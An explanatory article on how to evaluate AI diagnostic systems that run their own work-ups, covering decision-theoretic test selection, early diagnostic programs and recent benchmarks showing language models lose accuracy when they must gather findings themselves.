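# Evaluating AI diagnosticians that choose which tests to order

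## Diagnosis as a series of choices

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease or injury explains a patient's complaint. It rarely takes just one step. A clinician hears the complaint, thinks of possible causes, then asks a question, examines the patient or orders a test. The result helps the clinician choose the next step. This process is called *sequential diagnosis*, and all its questions, examinations and tests make up the *work-up*.

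Researchers have written computer programs for sequential diagnosis since the 1960s. The newest ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can carry on a conversation. These programs can conduct a whole work-up, in which they question the patient, order tests, interpret the results and settle on a diagnosis. In most evaluations of medical AI, however, the program receives a case in which the work-up is already done and only has to name the diagnosis.

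### One patient, two work-ups

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who became intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. The case comes from SDBench, a set of simulated work-ups that the researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built from published hospital cases. When OpenAI's model o3 tried the case with brief instructions, it settled on antibiotic toxicity as the explanation. It ordered a brain MRI and an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and gave the wrong diagnosis, at an estimated cost of $3,431. A second system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different duties. In its first round, the panel suggested that the patient might have got hold of something toxic inside the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering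 any test. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, a laboratory panel for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, and the system reached the right diagnosis at an estimated cost of $795.

This case shows how much can depend on the order of the steps. But Nori and colleagues chose it to illustrate a point, and one case proves little about either system.

They do not name the published case, but it is very probably *Case 13-2019* (Fenves, Mojtahed and colleagues, 2019), from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal's *Case Challenge* (2019) version, which stops before the answer and invites readers to vote on it, begins with a 54-year-old man who had been drinking up to a gallon of vodka a day and had just stopped. In the emergency department the doctors asked about his symptoms, which were headache, nausea and a feeling of insects crawling on his skin. They examined him and found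 a fast pulse, a mild tremor in the arms and a twitching tongue. They tested his blood and urine and took a CT scan of his head, which showed no bleeding or stroke. Everything fitted alcohol withdrawal, so the doctors treated him for it, and he got better.

On the fifth day a nurse found him barely responsive, an hour after he had been awake and talking, and his doctors again had to choose how to investigate. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a National Academies report by a US expert committee on diagnostic error, distinguishes four ways of gathering information: talking to the patient, examining, testing, and referring to or consulting other clinicians. The doctors used most of them in quick succession. An examination showed rapid breathing and a newly swollen abdomen. A second head CT was normal. The neurology service saw him, and later the surgeons did. He was also given naloxone,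 the antidote to opioids, and did not respond, which counted against an opioid overdose. A treatment can thus double as a test, though the National Academies warn that it is an unreliable one, because some patients don't respond even when the diagnosis is right and others improve for unrelated reasons.

Compared with this, o3's test orders look less strange. The hospital also recorded an EEG, which showed general slowing and no sign of seizures. But o3 failed to ask an inexpensive question that could have helped, and it seems to have paid little attention to timing. In the published account, the man received antibiotics only after he collapsed, so they can hardly have caused the collapse. If the simulation kept to that order, checking the sequence of events would have weakened o3's explanation at no cost.

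Doctors make the same mistake. The National Academies cite Verghese and colleagues, who complained in 2011 that clinicians often skip the history and physical examination and go straight to testing. In a commentary for a US government patient-safety service, the liver specialist Stewart discusses another inpatient case involving hand sanitizer and advises taking a thorough alcohol history at admission whenever staff suspect alcohol misuse. For the first patient, the laboratory panel was still necessary, and the question about sanitizer identified it as the test worth ordering.

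A diagnostician must also decide when to stop gathering information. According to the National Academies, clinicians judge throughout the process whether they have collected enough. They can stop well short of certainty, once they are sure enough to choose a treatment sensibly, given the possible effects of the treatment and of another test, and the harm a delay would do. The committee gives the example of a 90-year-old lawyer, still practicing, with a new 1.5-centimeter nodule in the lung. A biopsy was so risky for him, and cancer so likely, that his doctors were comfortable giving radiation without one. Stopping before the evidence justifies it is called *premature closure*. o3's error was similar. The system kept testing, but only within an explanation it had adopted too soon, and more tests of that kind could not correct the mistake.

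### How a result changes a probability

A *differential diagnosis* is the list of conditions that a diagnostician still considers possible. On the fifth day, this man's list could reasonably have included an unwitnessed seizure, an infection, a side effect of his medicines, and poisoning. Ideally, each condition on the list has a probability. A disease's *pretest probability* is its probability before a given test result is known, and it depends on who the patient is and on everything learned so far.

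Two numbers describe how good a test is: its *sensitivity*, the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. Measuring either requires an independent way of knowing who has the disease. When evaluators grade a diagnostician, they use a *reference diagnosis* for this purpose, which is the diagnosis they accept as correct. For a published hospital case, it is normally the hospital's final diagnosis.

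Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, ties these quantities together. Suppose that a disease has a pretest probability of 30%, and that the test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 such patients, 300 have the disease and 270 of them test positive. Of the 700 without it, 70 test positive all the same. A positive result therefore comes from a sick patient in 270 cases out of 340:

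(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The positive result raised the probability from 30% to about 79%. A negative result would have lowered it to about 4.5%, since 30 of the 660 patients who test negative are sick.

The same positive result is much weaker evidence in a patient who is unlikely to have the disease. If the pretest probability is 1%, a positive result raises the probability to only about 8%, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives. Clinicians do get this wrong. One example from the National Academies is a doctor who takes a positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient as proof of infection.

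In a work-up, the probability after one result becomes the pretest probability for the next. A second positive result on a test like the one above would raise the probability from 79% to about 97% if the two tests err independently. If the same thing causes both to err, the second adds much less. Questions work the same way as laboratory tests. Poisoning was one suspicion among several until someone asked about sanitizer. The confession made it the leading one, and a raised acetone level was then close to decisive.

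Few clinicians do this arithmetic at the bedside, and few findings come with such tidy numbers. The National Academies point out that almost no sign, symptom or test has perfect sensitivity or specificity. Isopropanol, an alcohol in some hand sanitizers, classically produces acetone in the blood and urine without making the blood acidic, according to a passage from Fenves and colleagues that a toxicology site reprints under the title *What characterizes isopropanol intoxication?*. But their own patient had acidic blood. If this is the SDBench patient in the sanitizer case, anyone who ruled out isopropanol because of the acidic blood would have missed the correct diagnosis.

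### The written case that supplies everything

Most examinations of students and AI systems use *static vignettes*, written cases that supply all their findings at once and require an answer. Some vignettes are interactive. In *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India*, an interviewer played the patient, began with the main complaint and gave further findings only when the health worker asked for them.

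Examiners had good reasons to prefer the static kind. Every candidate faces the same patient, so examiners don't have to adjust scores for differences in difficulty between patients. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* notes that vignettes also cost less than hiring actors to play patients, and *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* adds that they take very little time to score with explicit criteria. In the United States, the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) replaced essays with multiple-choice questions in its main written papers in 1954, after a three-year comparison of the two. Such questions now typically open with a short vignette.

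Exams also need many questions to score candidates reliably. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) typically recommends 100 or more for a score that would be much the same on a second sitting, which leaves room only for short cases. Examiners did try longer cases, such as the "patient management problem", in which the candidate chose what to ask and what to test, much as in SDBench. But a candidate's score on one problem did not predict the score on the next well, and Norcini (1985) took this to imply that the scores would be quite unreliable. Still, the US licensing examination has long included computer simulations in which the patient's condition changes with what the candidate does (Margolis and Clauser, 2020).

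Vignettes are even more attractive to AI developers. They can test a program on thousands of vignettes in a short time, with no patient, actor or examiner present. A script can compare the program's choices with the answer key, and the developers can repeat the test on the next model.

The drawback is that a vignette's writer has already done part of the diagnosis. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* quotes an early definition, from Alexander and Becker in 1978, in which a vignette refers to "what are thought to be the most important factors" in the decision, so someone has to judge beforehand which factors those are. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) tells question writers to "only include information necessary to answer the question". NBME asks for all the relevant facts, warns against following real patients too closely because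 they are complicated and often atypical, and advises that patients in vignettes should ideally tell the truth. The man who drank hand sanitizer would make a poor vignette patient by these standards, because he revealed the decisive fact only when asked.

Vignettes test not only memory but also the skill of picking out the findings that matter from a page of text. The NBME once set the same question about a childhood kidney disease in three forms. When the question named the syndrome, 90% of the weakest fifth of candidates answered correctly. That fell to 82% when a short vignette replaced the name and 66% when a longer one did, while the strongest fifth stayed at 98% or 99% on all three forms.

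Looking for a finding that is not on the page is another skill. The journal's version of the sanitizer case includes a passing remark that the man had not left his room before he collapsed, from which a reader can infer that whatever harmed him was probably within reach of his bed. A doctor on the ward would have had to think of asking. Nori and colleagues argue that static cases can make a model look more competent than it is, because they give it no opportunity to order tests indiscriminately or to stick with its first diagnosis while evidence is still coming in.

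### What an evaluation then has to measure

When an AI diagnostician also chooses which tests to order, an evaluation has to measure its accuracy, the cost and burden of the work-up, how well it judges when to stop testing or hand over the case, and whether the results hold for other patients.

Accuracy is still the share of cases in which the final diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis, but the system can now be wrong either because it reasoned badly from the right findings or because it never obtained them. A static vignette supplies the findings and tests only the reasoning, so a high score does not show how accurate the same system would be if it had to obtain the findings itself.

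The cost and burden of a work-up include money, pain, risk, waiting, and the further tests that follow a false alarm. SDBench counts dollars, which Nori and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the rest. Dollars are easy to add up, but they are a crude measure of what a patient goes through during a biopsy.

A system must also decide when it has enough information to make a diagnosis and when to defer. *Deferral* means passing a case or a decision to a clinician, much like a doctor's referral. An evaluation that requires a final diagnosis for every patient cannot test whether a system defers when it should, because it gives the system no option to defer.

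Whether results carry over depends heavily on the *case mix*, the proportions of diseases, severities and healthy people among the patients. One reason, shown by the arithmetic above, is that a positive result that is credible at a pretest probability of 30% is usually a false alarm at 1%. SDBench contains no healthy patients, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot measure how often a system would find disease in someone who has none. The value of the decisive question in the sanitizer case also depends on the setting. It is well worth asking on a ward full of people in alcohol withdrawal, but hardly ever in an ordinary family practice.

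## When a test is worth ordering: the theory

The question about hand sanitizer cost almost nothing, so it needed no justification. Most tests cost more, and many have results that don't change the treatment. According to decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, a clinician should order a test if knowing the result would improve the decision, on average, by more than the test costs.

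### The value of a single test

The calculation starts from how bad each mistake is. Suppose a treatment gives benefit B to people who have a certain disease and causes harm C to people who don't. Withholding it from a sick patient loses B, and giving it to a healthy one loses C. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the expected loss is p × B from withholding the treatment and (1 − p) × C from giving it. A doctor who must decide at once should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

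If B is 9 and C is 1, missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. That makes the expected losses from treating and from withholding treatment equal when the probability of disease is 10%. The doctor should treat above that probability and withhold treatment below it.

Now add a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and consider 1,000 patients with a pretest probability of 30%. Without the test, the best choice is to treat them all, which harms the 700 healthy ones and costs 700 units, or 0.70 per patient. With the test, the doctor treats only those who test positive. The test misses 30 of the 300 sick patients, at 9 units each, and 140 healthy patients get a needless treatment, at 1 unit each. The total is 410 units, or 0.41 per patient. The difference, 0.29, is the test's *value of information*, the expected gain in decision quality from learning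 the result, before subtracting the cost of getting it. Let R stand for the test's own cost and harm, in the same units:

net value = expected loss if deciding now − expected loss if deciding after the result − R

If the test is a tenth as bad as a needless treatment (R = 0.1), its net value is 0.19 and the doctor should order it. If it is half as bad (R = 0.5), the net value is −0.21, and these patients are better off if the doctor treats them straight away. R has to cover all the test's downsides, including its price, so dollars must be converted into the units of B and C, which is a separate problem.

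### Two thresholds

Whether a test is worth ordering for a patient depends on the pretest probability of disease. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this probability. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing threshold" and treat without testing above the "test-treatment threshold". The doctor should order the test and act on its result only when the probability falls between the two.

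At each threshold, testing and its alternative have the same expected loss. Write TPR for the true-positive rate (the sensitivity), FNR for the share of sick people the test misses, TNR for the true-negative rate (the specificity) and FPR for the share of healthy people who test positive. Testing has an expected loss of p × FNR × B + (1 − p) × FPR × C + R. Setting this equal to p × B, the loss from withholding treatment, and solving for p gives

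testing threshold = (FPR × C + R) / (FPR × C + TPR × B)

Setting it equal to (1 − p) × C, the loss from treating, gives

test-treatment threshold = (TNR × C − R) / (TNR × C + FNR × B)

For the test above, with R = 0.1, these come to 0.3 / 8.3, or about 3.6%, and 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%. As the test becomes more harmful, the range closes in from both sides:

| Cost and harm of the test (R) | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
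|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 18% |
| 0.63 | 10% | 10% |

The range shrinks toward 10%, the probability at which treating and withholding treatment are equally good and a test result is most useful. If R is above 0.63, nobody should have the test. Even a free and harmless test is useless to a patient whose probability of disease is 60%, because the doctor would treat that patient whatever the result. The doctors of the 90-year-old lawyer with the lung nodule judged that his probability of disease was already above the test-treatment threshold.

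The formulas treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but for many tests, such as blood levels, they depend on the cutoff chosen for a positive result. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan, 2026) points out that the best cutoff depends on the pretest probability, and shows that ignoring this leads to undertesting, the omission of tests whose benefit justifies their cost and harm. In a patient who probably doesn't have the disease, the main worry is a false positive, so a stricter cutoff makes sense. If a stricter cutoff in the worked example lowered the sensitivity to 70% and raised the specificity to 95%, the testing threshold at R = 0.1 would fall from 3.6% to 2.4%. Some patients who fall below the threshold under the fixed formula would then benefit from testing.

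### Less uncertainty without a better decision

At a pretest probability of 60%, a positive result on the test in the example raises the probability to 87% and a negative one lowers it to 16%. Both are above the 10% treatment threshold, so the doctor treats either way and the value of information is zero. The test is most valuable at a pretest probability of 10%. Yet it removes more than two and a half times as much uncertainty at 60% as at 10%, as measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A program that always picks the test expected to narrow the differential diagnosis most will therefore order some tests that cannot change any decision.

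Gorry's MIT doctoral thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967), makes the same point with a patient who has one of three viruses. If doctors treat all three the same way, there may be no value in finding out which one it is. Gorry then supposes that the treatments differ, but that confusing the viruses does less harm than the tests needed to tell them apart. In both cases, a doctor is right to stop at "one of three viruses", although an examiner who wanted a single name would mark that answer incomplete.

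Patients also have other reasons to want a diagnosis, such as learning what to expect or whether their family is at risk. B and C leave these reasons out because they count only the effects of treatment. The reasons don't contradict the theory, but anyone who thinks a test is worthwhile because of them should be able to put a value on the knowledge and add it to the calculation.

### Looking beyond the next test

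So far the doctor has considered one test and then decided. A work-up usually includes several tests, and choosing the best next test can miss a good sequence.

Suppose a blood test and a scan are available for the disease. Each is as accurate as the test above and has R = 0.05, and their errors are independent. The pretest probability is 2%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are sick, and the blood test is positive in 18 of them and in 196 healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease to 18 / 214, or 8.4%, which is still below the 10% needed for treatment. Used alone, neither test can change any decision, so each has a value of zero. A program that judges one test at a time therefore orders neither and treats no one.

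It would do better to order the blood test and then scan the 214 patients who test positive. The scan is positive in about 16 sick patients and 39 healthy ones. Each of these patients has a 29% probability of being sick, and the doctor treats them. Treating them gains about 107 units on balance. The blood tests and scans cost 61, which leaves a gain of 46. Ordering both tests for everyone at the outset would cost 100 units and leave about 7, so most of the gain comes from waiting for the first result.

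To find the best sequence of tests, a diagnostician has to consider every test, every result, every test that could follow each result, and so on. Gorry calculated how fast this tree of possibilities grows. With ten tests that each have two possible results, there are 20 decision points after one test, 5,760 after three and 967,680 after five.

Computer scientists now describe the whole problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The patient has a disease that the diagnostician cannot see directly, which makes the process partially observable. The available actions are the tests and the final decisions, which can include deferral. Each action has a cost, and each test gives results with probabilities that depend on the disease. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the patient's present condition and the action taken, so the diagnostician needs to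 remember nothing about the past except the current probability of each disease. This set of probabilities is the "belief", b. The lowest expected loss that anyone can achieve from there, V(b), is the smaller of two quantities:

- the expected loss of the best final decision at b
- the lowest value, over all available tests, of the test's cost plus the average of V over the beliefs that its results would lead to

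V appears on both sides because the value of a test depends on what the diagnostician can still do after it. The one-step rule instead assumes that the diagnostician makes a final decision immediately after the next result. In the example above, that assumption makes the blood test look worthless.

In 1967, Gorry used statistical decision theory to formulate essentially this problem for a patient whose disease does not change during the work-up. He noted that the difficulty was computational rather than conceptual, and his program usually looked only one test ahead. A POMDP also allows the patient's condition to change, as it did for the man who collapsed on his fifth day in hospital.

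In one experiment, Gorry set the loss for missing one type of bone tumor at 100 times the loss for missing any other, then ran seven simulated cases. The program diagnosed that tumor in all seven, after at most five tests each, and often while the probabilities were still spread widely across diagnoses. Gorry explained that hardly any single test was likely to change the expected loss much, and that the program never considered sequences of tests that might have done so.

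### What the early programs achieved

Gorry's program was one of the first to choose its own tests by weighing their cost against their value. Gorry and Barnett described it in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1968), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The program stored medical knowledge as probabilities, applied Bayes' theorem to the findings, and recalculated the value of the remaining tests as results came in. Gorry and Barnett also described its use for heart defects present from birth in *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (1968). Gorry's thesis gives the results case by case.

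Gorry first tried the program on twelve real patients with bone tumors of nine possible types. Given all the findings, from an average of 30 tests, the program agreed with the pathologist in ten cases. When it received the results of about ten tests and chose the rest itself, it reached the same twelve diagnoses with an average of 16.7 tests by Gorry's count. But almost all the "tests" were features of one X-ray image, such as the shape of the tumor's edge. Gorry acknowledged that once the image existed, reading one more feature from it cost practically nothing, so using fewer tests saved little.

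The program had to distinguish among 35 heart diagnoses, including a normal heart. Homer Warner, who had built an earlier diagnostic program, supplied the probabilities and nine case histories with diagnoses confirmed by follow-up such as catheterization or autopsy. The program received the results of seven tests and chose an average of 5.8 more; the full set had 33 tests. Gorry correctly judged its performance comparable to that with all the findings, but his tables show that the leading diagnosis was right in only three of the nine cases either way. The program diagnosed congenital mitral disease, a heart valve defect, in the patient whose heart was normal.

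The skipped tests would not have changed the program's leading diagnosis in any of the nine cases, so in that sense the saving is real. But they might have helped a better diagnostician, and a count of tests saved is of little use when most of the diagnoses are wrong. The cases may also have been unusually hard. Warner's program had performed about as well as experienced physicians in earlier comparisons, yet it arrived at the same probabilities on these nine.

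Gorry also tried a shortcut to save computing time. The program set aside any test that didn't currently look worthwhile, and reconsidered it only after running out of promising ones. On the heart cases, this cut the number of possibilities the program examined by about 40%, but raised the average number of tests it chose from 5.8 to 7. In one bone tumor case, the program with the shortcut settled on the wrong tumor with 73% probability, while the ordinary version had reached the right one with 78%. Gorry compared the shortcut to a diagnostician who "seizes upon an initial view of the problem" and gives it up reluctantly. This resembles what doctors call premature closure, as does o3's error in the sanitizer case. In Gorry's program, the cause was a rule for reconsidering tests that responded too slowly to new findings, rather than anything psychological.

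The next program dealt with acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, and weighed treatments as well as tests. Betaque and Gorry described an early version in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (1971), and Gorry published a fuller one with the nephrologist Jerome Kassirer and others in 1973. The 1971 version made the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90% of cases. Its probabilities and preferences also came from experts, so the agreement mostly shows that the program could reproduce expert judgment. If the experts ordered too many tests, a program that agreed with them would have too.

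Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, took on a larger set of diseases (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, 1992). More than 60 diseases can affect a lymph node, and many look alike under the microscope. Pathfinder's developers began work in 1983, found early decision-theoretic methods too limited, tried others, and returned to probability and decision theory when their experiments favored it. According to *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1992), the program was as accurate as the expert whose knowledge it contained. This is a stronger result than Gorry's three in nine, but it doesn't show how many observations a pathologist could have skipped. Pathologists later used a commercial version, Intellipath, for diagnosis and teaching.

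### Where the probabilities came from

All of these programs needed someone to supply their probabilities. Warner's table for heart disease had 35 conditions and 57 findings, or nearly 2,000 probabilities, and he could fill it only because his group had studied such patients for years. Where comparable patient records did not exist, experts had to estimate the probabilities, including those for diseases they had rarely seen.

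A program needs many more probabilities when findings depend on one another. Ten yes-or-no findings that are independent within a disease can be described with ten probabilities, but if nothing is known about how they are connected, they require 1,023, one fewer than the number of possible combinations. Developers could assume independence to reduce that number, but the program may then count the same evidence twice and give a diagnosis too high a probability. As a compromise, Pathfinder used a "belief network", a diagram of which findings influence which others. *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II*, by Heckerman and Nathwani, explains how this let the expert supply probabilities only for the connections that mattered. It made a system for 60 diseases feasible, though only within one specialty and with a great deal of work from one expert.

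The numbers also go out of date and transfer poorly from one place to another. Gorry expected that a program moved to another region would need new probabilities, and suggested that a doctor might adjust them by hand during an epidemic. Szolovits and Pauker recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that by the early 1970s he had turned away from the older probabilistic methods altogether. The theory still specified exactly how a program should use its probabilities and losses, but developers had no easy way to obtain either for medicine as a whole.

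Language models remove part of this obstacle because they can estimate a probability for almost any disease and finding without years of interviews. But these estimates may be inaccurate, and they are harder to trace to a source than the entries in Warner's table.

### What evaluators have to state and check

Whether a system ordered too many tests depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is. In another of Gorry's simulated cases, the program gave a giant cell tumor more than three times the probability of a chondroblastoma, a rarer tumor, but still chose the chondroblastoma because Gorry had assigned a very large loss to missing it. The patient had the giant cell tumor, so a count of correct diagnoses would record an error, but the decision was right given the stated losses and the findings so far.

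Gorry proposed scoring a diagnostician by adding the cost of the tests to the loss from the decision actually made. He argued against using the expected loss because it depends on the diagnostician's own probabilities, so a doctor could earn a high rating just by believing strongly in a diagnosis. He acknowledged that the losses are hard to set, because they have to put a missed cold and a missed cancer on one scale, and the patient, the doctor and society may each set them differently.

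Evaluators can report accuracy and cost separately, as Nori and colleagues do, and let readers choose the losses. But separate figures rank two systems only if one is at least as good as the other on both measures. If one system spends $1,000 more per case than another and is right five percentage points more often, it is the better choice only for someone who would spend more than $20,000 to avoid a misdiagnosis.

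The probabilities need checking as well, because the decision to stop depends on them. In the worked example with R = 0.1, the test is worth ordering when the probability is 30%. A system that mistakenly estimated it at 50%, which is above the test-treatment threshold, would treat without testing, at an average loss of 0.19 per patient. Evaluators can detect such mistakes by checking the system's *calibration* over many cases. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses to which it gives a probability of 80% should turn out to be right.

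Gorry's tables allow a rough version of this check. In the bone tumor cases, the program's final diagnoses had an average probability of 80%, and ten of the twelve were right. In the heart cases, the average was 82% but only three of the nine were right, far too few to match that average even in so small a sample. One of those patients had a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. The program chose a single test, put the probability of a different defect at 96% and stopped. When given every finding, it put the probability of the same wrong diagnosis at 100%.

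## What changes when a case is revealed step by step

Gorry's program reached the same leading diagnoses whether it received every finding or chose its own tests. Language models usually do much worse when they have to collect the findings themselves. One difference is that Gorry's program chose from a fixed list of tests, while a language model generally has to come up with its own questions.

### Five ways to present a case

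Evaluators can reveal a case in at least five ways, and each one demands something more of the system.

| Design | What the system has to work with | Skill the design adds |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | Every finding at once | Interpreting findings and recalling which diseases fit them |
| Staged release | Findings in installments that someone else chose | Forming a differential diagnosis early and revising it |
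| Free questioning | A patient who answers questions | Thinking of what to ask, piecing the answers together, deciding when to stop |
| Questioning and test orders | A patient, plus results on request | Choosing examinations and tests, and reading raw results |
| The same with costs | A patient, plus results at a price | Judging whether a result is worth its price |

Each row of the table requires all the skills in the rows above it, so a low score near the bottom can have many causes. SDBench, which charges for tests, belongs in the last row. Some evaluations fall between rows. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a set of psychiatric cases, reveals the sections of each case in a fixed order for as long as the model requests more, so the model can choose when to stop but not what to learn next.

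### Findings that arrive in stages

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) took the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and cut each one off at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's model o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

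At triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission, o1 had reached 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, and o1's lead over the better physician at triage was nine patients. Still, this is good evidence that a language model can do well with little information, and it comes from ordinary hospital records that had not been tidied up for an exam.

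o1's result is weaker evidence about how well it could run a work-up. Its accuracy rose by more than 14 percentage points between triage and admission because hospital staff had examined the patients and ordered tests in between. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, similarly said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* found a gain of about the same size on 104 other hard cases, where the best accuracy was 42.2% from the history and physical examination and 55.9% once basic laboratory and imaging results were added.

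Brodeur and colleagues also asked an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, which test it would order next in 136 published hospital cases. Two physicians compared its answers with what the hospital had done. They judged the choice correct in 87.5% of cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. But in a published case, someone else has already gathered the findings that point to the decisive test, so choosing it is much easier than planning a work-up from one sentence.

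In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, in that order, by selecting a set of options from a list. They did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. Across all models, accuracy on questions about which tests to order was about 13 percentage points lower than on the final diagnosis and 8 points higher than on the differential. The gap between choosing tests and the final diagnosis was 12 points for GPT-4o, 15 for DeepSeek V3 and 16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

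The most quoted figure from this study is harsher, with every model failing more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, according to HealthDay (2026), which put failure rates for final diagnosis below 40%. A model failed a question unless it chose all the correct options and no incorrect ones, so a list missing one correct option counted the same as a list that was entirely wrong. The models' average accuracy over all questions ranged from 81% to 90%, which is possible only if that measure gave partial credit.

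Differences in marking probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, both of which included o1. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for a list that contained the right disease or a close relative, whereas Rao and colleagues required the whole list to match an answer key. Rao and colleagues also switched off the optional reasoning settings and had no physicians for comparison. Their finding that models choose tests less well than they name diseases is more robust, because they marked both tasks the same way. A poor choice of test had no consequences in either study, since the model received the next findings whatever it had suggested.

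### Models that have to ask

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, which turns written cases into conversations. The study used 2,000 cases, most of them from US medical licensing exam questions. One language model played the patient and answered in everyday language, while the model under test asked about symptoms, history and medicines until it was ready to give a diagnosis.

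With four answers to choose from, GPT-4 scored 82.0% on the written cases and 62.7% in conversation. Without the choices, it scored 48.6% on the written cases and 26.4% in conversation. GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model also lost about 20 points in the multiple-choice version. The small Llama 2 model lost only 8, but it had started at 39.5%, not very far above the 25% expected from guessing.

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is built from the same kind of exam question and a set of skin cases. The model starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and at each turn it can ask a question or give its answer. On the exam questions, Llama 3 70B scored 84.7% with the full case and 58.5% with only the opening information and no chance to ask. When it could ask, its score dropped to 55.1%, so the option to gather information made it slightly worse. It scored 46.3% from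 the question and answer choices alone, with no information about the patient, so even 55.1% overstates its ability.

### Models that also order tests

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt exam questions as simulated consultations in which the model must request test results. Accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of the score on the original questions, though drops this large were not typical. Models based on Claude 3.5 did best in most settings.

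Unlike exam questions, which describe invented patients, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the hospital records of 2,400 real people for MIMIC-CDM. All had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall). The model received the history of the present illness and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans.

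Hager and colleagues could test only open models because privacy rules kept the data away from commercial services. Llama 2 Chat scored 58.8% with all the information and 45.5% when it had to ask for it. Of two models derived from Llama 2, OASST fell from 67.8% to 54.9% and WizardLM from 65.1% to 53.9%. These losses of 11 to 13 points are smaller than GPT-4's in CRAFT-MD, perhaps because the models were given the history without having to ask and the cases covered only four diseases. The models also did poorly with all the information, averaging 16 to 25 points less than four hospital doctors on 80 of the cases.

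### Whether newer models have closed the gap

These models are now old, but the newer ones that researchers have tested still show the gap. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long and Wei, January 2026) reported that success rates for ten models fell by about 20% on average when the models had to collect the evidence, and by more for rare diseases. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* built a version of CRAFT-MD from neurosurgery board questions and also found a drop, though accuracy improved when the system had structured access to clinical data.

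*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters with the original laboratory tables, scans and biopsy images. The model starts from a one-sentence referral and has up to 50 questions and test requests. In the full-case version, it receives everything it could have obtained by asking. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right or partly right. The last column comes from a further experiment, in which each model had to diagnose from the work-up that GLM 5.3 Flash had carried out.

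| Model | Full case | Own work-up | GLM 5.3 Flash's work-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model lost between 25 and 37 points when the case was revealed step by step. GPT-6 Luna ranked first at diagnosing a finished case but third when it ran the work-up itself. Most of these are lighter models, and none is its developer's strongest, so the drop could be smaller for the best current systems. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) covers 32 leading models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The best of them reached 68.1% when it had to request the data.

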